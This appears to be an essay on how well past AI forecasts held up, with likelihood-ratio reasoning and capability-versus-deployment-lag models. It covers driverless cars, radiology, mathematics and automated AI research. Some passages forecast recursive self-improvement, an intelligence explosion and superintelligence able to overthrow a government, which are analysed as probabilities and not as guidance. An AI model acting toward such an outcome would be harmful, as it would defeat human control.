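The format of Brooks's predictions helped him, because he wrote most of them as "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a prediction fails only if the event happens before that year, so a sceptic who makes one is right if the event is delayed for any reason or never happens. For example, he predicted that electric cars would reach 30% of American car sales no earlier than 2027. By his figures, their share was still below 9% in 2025. He calls himself "way too optimistic", but the prediction as he wrote it is almost certain to be right.

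Predictions that something will happen by a given date are riskier, and Brooks also made some of those. He expected a widely recognized "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027, based on research that had already been published. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction. The timing was right, and the key paper had come out in 2017, but he graded himself generously because language models are a form of deep learning.

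He has judged another of his predictions more harshly. He predicted that conversational assistants with long-term memory would be in use by 2025, and in 2026 he marked this as too optimistic, although ChatGPT had been able to remember details between conversations since 2024. Whether that feature fulfilled the prediction depends on how much memory he had in mind.

Hidden human help causes the most trouble in settling predictions. Brooks created his "hemming and hawing" category for cases where a machine seems to have done something earlier than he predicted, but with help from people the company doesn't mention. He refused to count Cruise's San Francisco taxis as driverless in 2023, after Cruise admitted that staff intervened a few per cent of the time. He assumed the same of Waymo, because it had not clearly said otherwise.

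The ruling did not change Brooks's score on Cruise, since he had predicted a limited service no earlier than 2021. It matters for his prediction that no major city would have a driverless service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a limited area. Brooks classed Waymo's San Francisco service as doubtful because of its remote staff, and also noted that it is less flexible than a human driver about where it stops. But with only about one stop for remote assistance every 200 miles in California, it now looks much more as if the prediction was simply wrong, and too pessimistic.

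His record on the spread of driverless taxis is stronger. He said they would not reach 50 of the 100 largest American cities before 2028. Waymo had at most 15 operating areas in November 2026, so it would need to more than triple that number in about a year to prove him wrong.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was completely obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

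This combined a forecast about software with advice about jobs. The software did improve a great deal. By 2025 American regulators had authorized hundreds of AI tools for radiology, and some had performed well in large trials. In Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram, a trial with about 80,000 women used AI to decide which scans needed only one. In the AI group, radiologists detected at least as many cancers with 44% fewer readings.

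But the jobs did not disappear. American training programmes offered a record number of places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, and hospitals struggled to fill very well-paid posts. The New York Times reported the same year that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had increased its radiology staff by 55% since 2016.

One reason is that radiologists also choose scans, carry out procedures and talk to patients and other doctors. A study in three hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time reading images. If software cut all of that reading by 44%, as in the Swedish trial, a radiologist would save about 16% of the working day. Growing demand for scans could easily fill that time. Most of the tools also detect only one or a few conditions, so a hospital that installs one still needs somebody to look for everything else.

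Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a fair defence of the claim about software, at least for some kinds of scan. It doesn't justify the advice, which depended on software taking over nearly the whole job within the time it takes to train a radiologist.

### Forecasts that AI overtook

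Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave machines an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI's agents solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, less than three years after the survey. The researchers had expected a robot to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI could solve such a problem, but no company has yet shown a robot that can.

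The Forecasting Research Institute's panel came closer, but its forecast was still too late. In 2025 its median expert gave about a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030, and a 60% chance by 2040. Mayland gave 40% by 2030, partly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis's estimate was right to within a few months, although a rival company found a solution first.

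Mayland gave only a 2% chance by 2027 on the same question, and this forecast will probably be correct as well. The panel's rules count a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognizes the solution. The institute waits at least two years after publication, so it can't recognize the Navier–Stokes proof before September 2028. A score based on the official rules would therefore count the problem as unsolved in 2027, even though a computer had already checked the proof.

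Some people were more confident than the panel. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had just given ChatGPT a D on one of his university exams, bet that no AI would earn As on five out of six of them by the beginning of 2029. Two months later GPT-4 took the same exam and got an A. It soon got another A on an exam that could not have been in its training data.

Two other economists, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, had made a similar mistake about driving. In 2004 they used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task computers could hardly be expected to do, because nobody could write down all the rules a driver follows. Three years later, robots were making such turns in DARPA's contest. Their claim has held up much better as one about employment, since people still drive nearly all taxis and trucks.

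Forecasts about time horizons can go out of date within weeks. Experts surveyed in spring 2026 expected the best 80% horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR estimated the horizon of a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts' median date for eight hours was 2030. Going from 3 hours 6 minutes to eight hours would take less than one and a half doublings, or about ten months even at the older pace of one doubling every seven months.

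### Cotra's two forecasts for 2026

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts, by contrast, show how hard it is to correct an error partway through the year. In January, when the longest 50% horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast 24 hours by December. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent progress might have been faster. The 20th to 80th percentile range was 15 to 40 hours. Cotra later raised the guess to over 100 hours because of the result for Opus 4.6.

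The revision relied partly on a very uncertain measurement. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like 8 or 20 hours. Cotra acknowledged the noise but was also impressed by the browser and compiler that agents had written.

METR's November figure of 27 hours is well inside the January range, though it comes from harder tasks. The forecast Cotra withdrew may therefore prove better than its replacement. Cotra was probably right that the tests understated what agents could do on very precisely specified software projects, but the original question was not about that.

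### Whether the misses form a pattern

The cases can be sorted by the kind of claim and by how the forecast compares with what happened:

| Kind of claim | Forecast too early | Forecast too late | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does work on a computer that someone can check | None here | 2023 survey on famous mathematical problems; Caplan on exams | Hassabis on a Millennium Prize problem; Cotra in January 2026 |
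| A car drives itself | Carmakers in 2017; Christiano in 2016; Avent | Levy and Murnane on left turns; Brooks on San Francisco | Christiano in 2023 |
| AI takes over a profession | Hinton's advice on radiology | None here | Levy and Murnane on drivers' jobs |

The table suggests that forecasters have underestimated AI on checkable work and overestimated how soon it would operate unattended or replace people. This fits the evidence from benchmarks and driverless taxis, but the table adds little to it. The three car forecasts in the "too early" column all failed because driverless services spread slowly, so they count as little more than one observation. Most of the misses on checkable work also share one cause, the rapid improvement of language models since 2022. In addition, people remember many of these forecasts mainly because they were wrong.

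Deadlines also distort the record of forecasting errors. Before a forecast's date arrives, it can be proved wrong only if the event happens sooner than predicted. The researchers who expected a Millennium Prize problem to take until 2050 have already been proved too pessimistic, but if any were too optimistic about other milestones in the 2040s, we won't know for twenty years. Forecasts with short deadlines, such as the carmakers', have already had time to prove too optimistic.

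Questions that organizers fixed in advance give better evidence, because both failures and successes stay on the list. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. That supports the first half of the pattern. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in a survey about 2025 was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. The respondents were mostly junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to match people at everything by 2030, so they may have been more willing than most to predict rapid progress.

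The same survey counts against the other half of the pattern. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters had underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow in 2025 and overestimated public attention to AI. Measured by revenue, adoption came faster than forecasters expected. A programmer can start paying for a new model the day it is released and check everything it writes, while Waymo has to prepare each new city and its cars have to drive safely without a person checking every turn.

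## How much weight a forecaster should give each kind of claim

Coding agents came into wide use within months, while driverless taxis took decades, so neither a demonstration nor a benchmark score translates directly into a date. A forecaster has to decide how far each piece of evidence should move the forecast. Evidence favours one date over another only if it is likelier under that date. Dividing one chance by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which updates the odds:

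odds after = odds before × P(evidence if early) ÷ P(evidence if late)

A hypothetical forecaster thinks household robots will be ready to do a family's laundry unattended in either three years or twenty, and gives the earlier date a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The table shows how four pieces of evidence, each taken alone, would change that 20%. The numbers are invented, but their order fits the history of driverless cars.

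| Evidence | Chance of seeing it if robots are 3 years away | Chance if they are 20 years away | Likelihood ratio | New chance of the early date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can do laundry | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| A maker releases a film of a robot folding a shirt | 98% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| Failures in unfamiliar homes halve every year for three years | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |
| Robots do the laundry in 100 homes for six months with no remote help | 25% | 1% | 25 | 86% |

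Human hands prove that a manual job is physically possible, but they don't help a forecaster choose between an early and a late date for machines doing it, because hands would exist either way. An existence proof matters more to someone who suspects that the job can't be done. Suppose a doubter gives 30% to the early date, 50% to the late one and 20% to "never". A convincing existence proof rules out "never" and raises the other two to 37.5% and 62.5%, but the odds of early to late remain 3 to 5. Most people who argue about AI timelines already accept the possibility, so pointing to human brains should not change their forecasts.

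A maker would almost certainly have a good film to show if its robots were three years from ready, but it would probably have one if they were twenty years away too. Dickmanns's car drove most of the way from Munich to Denmark 25 years before the public could hail a driverless taxi. The forecaster also can't multiply the ratios for ten films from ten makers to get a combined ratio of more than 7, because the makers use similar methods and all publish their successes. The absence of any film would be much more informative. The chance of that is 2% if the robots are three years from ready and 20% if they are twenty years away, so it would cut the forecaster's probability of the early date from 20% to about 2%.

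A benchmark trend deserves more weight, because slow progress would often have broken it. Its main weakness is that nobody knows what score is good enough. The AI Futures Project once relied on METR's time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding. In their August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) called this method serviceable but badly flawed, because it is unclear what time horizon would be long enough, or whether any finite one would be. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

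A field record is the strongest of the four because robots that were far from ready would be very unlikely to achieve one. It counts fully only within the operating domain where it was collected, as Waymo's trouble on freeways showed after its good record on city streets. It also arrives late, because once robots have managed six months in 100 homes, the capability already exists and the forecaster mainly needs to know how soon other homes will have it.

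### Two real updates

Good progress can make an early date less likely if that date required even better progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (August 2025) compared the year's results with an earlier argument for very fast progress. If progress had been that fast, the best model might already have had a 50% time horizon of eight hours. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. This was faster than before but too slow for the most aggressive forecasts, so Greenblatt lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research before 2028. Greenblatt also saw a reasonable case for raising the estimated chance of this happening by 2033, because a steady trend is easier to trust, but thought the other evidence outweighed it.

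In November 2026, METR's assessment of Anthropic moved forecasts the other way by finding that progress was about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from it, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI's own contribution had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In the AI Futures Project's last model-based update, less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Lifland and colleagues therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In those, the median date for a "superhuman AI researcher" was February 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have automated researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. The dates were later when they also required the simulations to match an estimate of 1.2-fold for May, because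 that ruled out some of the steepest growth.

Keeping only the futures that fit the observation is a sound way to apply the likelihood rule if the model is roughly right. But the model gave this observation less than a 4% chance, which is also a sign that something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error but reached no firm conclusion. METR's estimate had a wide range, so the 1.7 is uncertain too. The finding is therefore good evidence for earlier dates, but much weaker evidence for any particular month.

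### Splitting a forecast into a capability date and a lag

Brooks tries to judge separately how fast research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and changes to the wider economy move, and thinks many people go wrong by assuming that the speeds are the same. A forecast of deployment needs at least two estimates, one for when the capability will arrive and one for the deployment lag after that. If *t* is the year in which the capability arrives, the chance of deployment by year *T* is

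P(deployed by *T*) = Σ P(capable at *t*) × P(lag ≤ *T* − *t*)

where the sum covers every year up to *T*.

Suppose a capability has a 30% chance of arriving in year 1, 25% in year 2, 20% in year 3, 10% in year 4 and 5% in year 5, with a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. One company wants to use it for office work that people can easily check, where half of all deployment lags are zero, 30% are one year and 20% are two years. Another company wants to use it in a machine that could kill somebody. The chance that this deployment lags by at most 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 years is 0%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 15%, respectively.

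| Year capability arrives | Chance | Years left | Office work: chance the lag fits | Contribution | Machine: chance the lag fits | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 4 | 100% | 30% | 15% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 25% | 3 | 100% | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 20% | 2 | 100% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
| 4 | 10% | 1 | 80% | 8% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 5% | 0 | 50% | 2.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 90% | | | 86% | | 8% |

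The two companies agree about the technology, but only the first should expect to be using it within five years. Even if the second company knew that the capability would arrive in year 1, its chance would rise only to 15%. A shorter lag would help more. If the chances of a lag of at most 1, 2, 3 and 4 years were 5%, 15%, 30% and 50% respectively, the company's chance of using the technology within five years would be 26%, with the capability dates unchanged.

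The formula assumes that the lag doesn't depend on when the capability arrives, which is often false. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In the fast one, the capability arrives in year 1 and the lag is one year. In the slow one, it arrives in year 4 and the lag is four years. The true chance of deployment by year 5 is 50%, because only the fast future has deployment by then. A forecaster who estimated the dates and the lags separately would also count futures that combine the date from one with the lag from the other, which can't happen, and would get 75%. For deployment by year 2, the same mistake gives 25%, when the true chance is still 50%.

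AI may also shorten the lag between capability and deployment after that lag has begun. Suppose a capability arrives in year 1 and a forecaster expects a ten-year lag, which puts deployment in year 11. If much better AI arrives in year 4 and cuts the remaining seven years to two, deployment comes in year 6. Patel made a similar argument to Karpathy on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025. He said that nobody has to plan how capable immigrants will fit into the economy, because they find jobs or start companies themselves, and that billions of humanlike AIs could do the same. Karpathy replied that Patel was assuming that a complete, flexible mind would arrive suddenly. He expected society to gradually absorb systems that do some things and fail at others.

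The best fix for both problems is to write out several complete scenarios, each with its own capability date, lag and probability, and add up the probabilities of those that reach deployment in time.

Lists of past lags between demonstration and use usually contain only technologies that people eventually used, so they make the typical lag look too short. Fusion power would be missing from such a list because its lag hasn't ended. A forecaster who applies a past lag to a new capability also has to measure both from similar starting points. If the lag for self-driving cars starts with the motorway drives of 1995, the forecaster must date the new capability from an equally limited demonstration, not from the day a system passes a demanding test.

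### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Six features of a job explain much of the difference between the two companies:

| Feature | Shorter lag | Longer lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | A chart needs redrawing | A passenger dies |
| Ease of checking | A computer can verify a proof | A legal strategy takes years to succeed or fail |
| Chance to retry | Code fails a test before release | A car turns across oncoming traffic |
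| Hardware | Users download an update | A company has to build vehicles and depots |
| Regulation | Nobody needs a licence | An agency must approve each drug |
| Fit with existing work | The tool runs in a programmer's usual editor | A hospital must replace its records system |

An easy check can make up for frequent errors. For example, a doctor can use an AI that often makes mistakes in letters to patients, as long as the doctor checks each letter before sending it.

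Hardware usually slows a technology's growth as well as its start. Brooks notes that the total number of launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew by 38% a year for eight years, which he calls a very high rate for a complex technology. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about seven years. Waymo grew faster for a while, with rides increasing fivefold in a year. A software company, by contrast, can reach ten times as many users while building only computing capacity for each one.

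Paul Christiano, who lost his early bets on driverless cars, thinks people have drawn too general a lesson from them. He argued in 2023 that driving depends unusually heavily on reliability, even when people do it. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the driver's main task is to avoid mistakes in the rare ones that matter. A programmer can think, write tests and review the code before anything happens. The exceptional moments that matter in programming also tend to be opportunities to do something valuable rather than dangers. He therefore saw little reason to expect reliability to delay automated programming as much as it delayed driverless cars.

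Karpathy, whose "march of nines" came from his work on cars, agrees that failures in many jobs do less harm than failures in driving. He includes "vibe coding", in which people accept whatever an AI writes for a casual project, among those jobs. But he thinks serious software is more like driving, because one security hole can do almost unlimited damage. Patel replied that a coding agent would be much harder to release if it were allowed only one mistake every seven years, roughly a human driver's record.

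Christiano's argument is stronger for writing code, while Karpathy's is stronger for running it. A programmer can test code and discard it if it fails, so an agent that writes code can be useful long before it is reliable. An agent that changes a bank's payment system without review lacks that safeguard, and its lag may be closer to that of the machine in the example. A forecaster who gives a single forecast for "AI programming" therefore has to specify which of these jobs it covers.

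Programming has since supported the case for a short lag. In October 2025 Karpathy expected AI to spread gradually, but early in 2026 he found it "hard to communicate how much programming has changed" in two months (quoted in Willison 2026). Christiano accepted one general lesson from cars, which is that throughout machine learning the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is larger than benchmark scores suggest. He would still allow a wide range for how long that gap takes to close.

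### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument for a long lag. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute compares AI to electricity and the internet, which they call normal technologies despite their enormous effects. The argument doesn't depend on AI being weak. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) warns that readers who moved towards the normal-technology view because GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it.

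In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit AI's effects on society more than capability will. Their example is medicine. If finding a drug took four years and testing it on patients took eight (invented numbers), an AI that found drugs instantly would cut the total from twelve years to eight, and a more capable one could save no more time at the discovery stage. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether testing could get faster, and ask whether computer simulation could replace some of it and whether regulators could work differently.

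This view is relevant to forecasts of when hospitals will use AI-designed drugs, how fast offices will reorganize and when economic growth will change. It is much less relevant to forecasts of when a system will first be able to do something. Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, perhaps through recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. He takes that possibility seriously, but doubts that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work.

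### The case that automated research needs no wide adoption

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on the possibility that AI companies will use their own agents to build better ones. These companies can use their agents before anyone else does, so the lag between having an agent and using it for this work is close to zero. If the agents do help, progress could speed up a great deal before hospitals or banks have changed anything. Evidence that ordinary firms adopt AI slowly is therefore almost irrelevant to this first step of the argument.

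Lifland and colleagues now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Besides the filtered model, they used several simple extrapolations that gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. One extends researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them, which Lifland and colleagues admit may be too high. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually everything and able to automate all white-collar work. This is a forecast of capability, so someone could accept it and still expect most offices to have human staff in 2028.

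The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Until November he gave even odds on a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace predicted in the group's AI 2027 scenario, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. The group deserves credit for checking its predictions, and its revisions follow the evidence, but they also suggest that the present dates could easily move again.

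Even if AI fully automates its own research, the effect depends on how strong the feedback is. Suppose each unit of progress lets AI produce a further *r* units with the same computing power. The total is 1 + *r* + *r*² + …, which comes to 2 units if *r* is 0.5 and 10 if *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the sum grows without bound, and progress continues until something else limits it.

Davidson (*Updates from METR report*, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages: better AI provides more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. METR's report was strong evidence for the first stage, because a moderate gain in capability had brought a large gain in labour. For the second stage, a doubling of speed rules out the strictest claim, that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour useless, but computing power could still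 become the limit later. Davidson therefore changed the expected date of automated research by a large amount, but only moderately changed the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps accelerating until it produces superintelligence. Even without an explosion, Davidson expects automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

This feedback also divides Kokotajlo from Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought the two together in late November. Kokotajlo put the chance of an explosion within the next few years at over 50%, and Erdil put it at 10% to 20%. This is not a huge disagreement in terms of likelihood ratios. Evidence four times as likely with an explosion as without one would move Erdil from 20% to 50%, and evidence nine times as likely would move him there from 10%. Erdil's median date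 for full automation is 2040, but he expects robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed by the end of 2027.

Christiano's forecast has moved close to Kokotajlo's. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that AI could cheaply replace any human expert by July 2033. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he now gives a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. The second event is different but at least as extreme, and its deadline is more than five years earlier.

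### Learning on the job

Patel's change of mind shows how one obstacle can matter greatly for some forecasts and little for others. In a June 2025 essay, he argued that large companies were failing to use AI because the models couldn't get better at a particular job with practice, an ability that makes employees valuable, rather than because managers were stodgy (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025). He compared using the models to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. He thought AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment if progress stopped there, and gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032.

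Patel blamed the limited use of AI in firms on models' inability to learn, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly blame slow organizations. If the inability to learn is the main obstacle, use should jump in many kinds of firm soon after models gain that ability. Use should still rise slowly at that point if organizations are the obstacle, though faster in new firms that have no old procedures to replace.

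Others thought the ability would come sooner. Greenblatt replied to the essay that people mostly learn by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does, and that AI was worse at this only by degree. A contributor to AI 2027 replied that automated research would speed up the discovery of better learning methods, and gave even odds that the ability would arrive by the end of 2028.

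In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) found it "super implausible" that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would work out how to build AGI. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, and in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expects superintelligence by 2030. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to ask deep new questions of its own, and he thinks AI research rewards the same kind of persistent search, because companies care more about whether a method works than why. He also cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

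In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) maintains his earlier argument about jobs. He still considers AI worse than people at almost everything and says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he now claims that AI needs to be good only at AI research, because it would then improve at everything else. His view implies a long wait for an AI video editor if people have to invent on-the-job learning, but a short wait if AI invents it.

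This depends on how easily AI research can be checked. Patel points to measures such as how well a model predicts unseen text and how fast it masters a new video game. Cindy Wu, one of his critics, objected that most of the work is turning vague goals into measures that a system can't game. Patel answered with a study he had paid for, which found that better data contributed more than better model designs to progress in the first stage of training since 2019. Most of the improvement in data came from filtering it and adding artificial examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without expertise in other fields.

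Kapoor and colleagues found contrary evidence when they asked leading agents to carry out open-ended AI research and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is strong evidence that those agents could not choose and pursue a research direction alone. It is weaker evidence against Patel's claim, because an agent could lower a model's error rate without being able to write a publishable paper. A better test would give agents a fixed amount of computing power and several months to build a model without human direction, then measure whether it was better across many kinds of work than a model built by people with the same resources.

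A forecaster can largely combine these views. Automated research might arrive in 2028 with almost no lag, while unattended AI in hospitals arrives years later. The views conflict over whether vastly better AI would shorten the lag in hospitals. Such AI could write the software, run the simulations and prepare the evidence for regulators in days, but some trials would still take as long as patients take to recover or relapse, and officials might respond to faster change with stricter rules. Nobody has observed such a case, so a forecaster should include some scenarios in which the lag becomes far shorter and some in which it hardly changes.

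### Writing a question that has one meaning

Vague wording makes it hard to learn from any of these forecasts. Anthropic, for example, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define the term before assessing the prediction, which it gave about a 6% chance. Redwood also wished that Anthropic had made intermediate predictions, which could have been checked sooner. The AI Futures Project's milestones are clearer and don't require wide adoption. But they depend on which staff or tools a company would rather give up. Companies are unlikely to face that choice, so somebody will have to judge whether a milestone has been reached.

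Patel's 2025 essay offers a good example to rewrite. He gave even odds that by 2028 AI "can do taxes end-to-end" for his company, matching a week's work by a capable manager, including chasing receipts and emailing people for invoices. This is already more precise than most forecasts, but "can" leaves room for argument. An agent might succeed one year and fail the next, or succeed only because the developer's staff fixed its mistakes. It might also work for Patel's business and not for a restaurant. Three separate questions would remove most of the doubt:

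1. **Capability.** By 31 December 2028, will an AI system prepare a correct federal tax return for at least one of ten small American businesses that an independent accountant has chosen? It must start from the business's email and online accounts, and nobody may help it except the owner, who may answer questions for up to one hour.
2. **Deployment readiness.** By the same date, will a service on public sale do this for 300 customers in a row, under the same limit on help, for less than an accountant would charge? A blind review must find no more returns with serious errors than in 300 similar returns by paid accountants.
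3. **Adoption.** Will services that meet the second standard prepare at least 5% of American small-business returns filed in 2029, according to a named survey that the forecasters have agreed on in advance?

The limit on help must cover the developer's remote staff, or the second question will have the same problem Brooks had with Waymo. The questions should also state who decides what counts as a serious error.

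One forecaster might answer 90%, 40% and 3%, and another 90%, 85% and 60%. They largely agree about the technology, but the second expects a much shorter lag. A single question about whether AI "can do taxes" would hide that disagreement. Asking separate questions also separates legal obstacles from technical ones. If Congress banned the sale of AI tax services in 2027, the answers to the second and third questions would probably be no, but a test on ten businesses could still settle the first.
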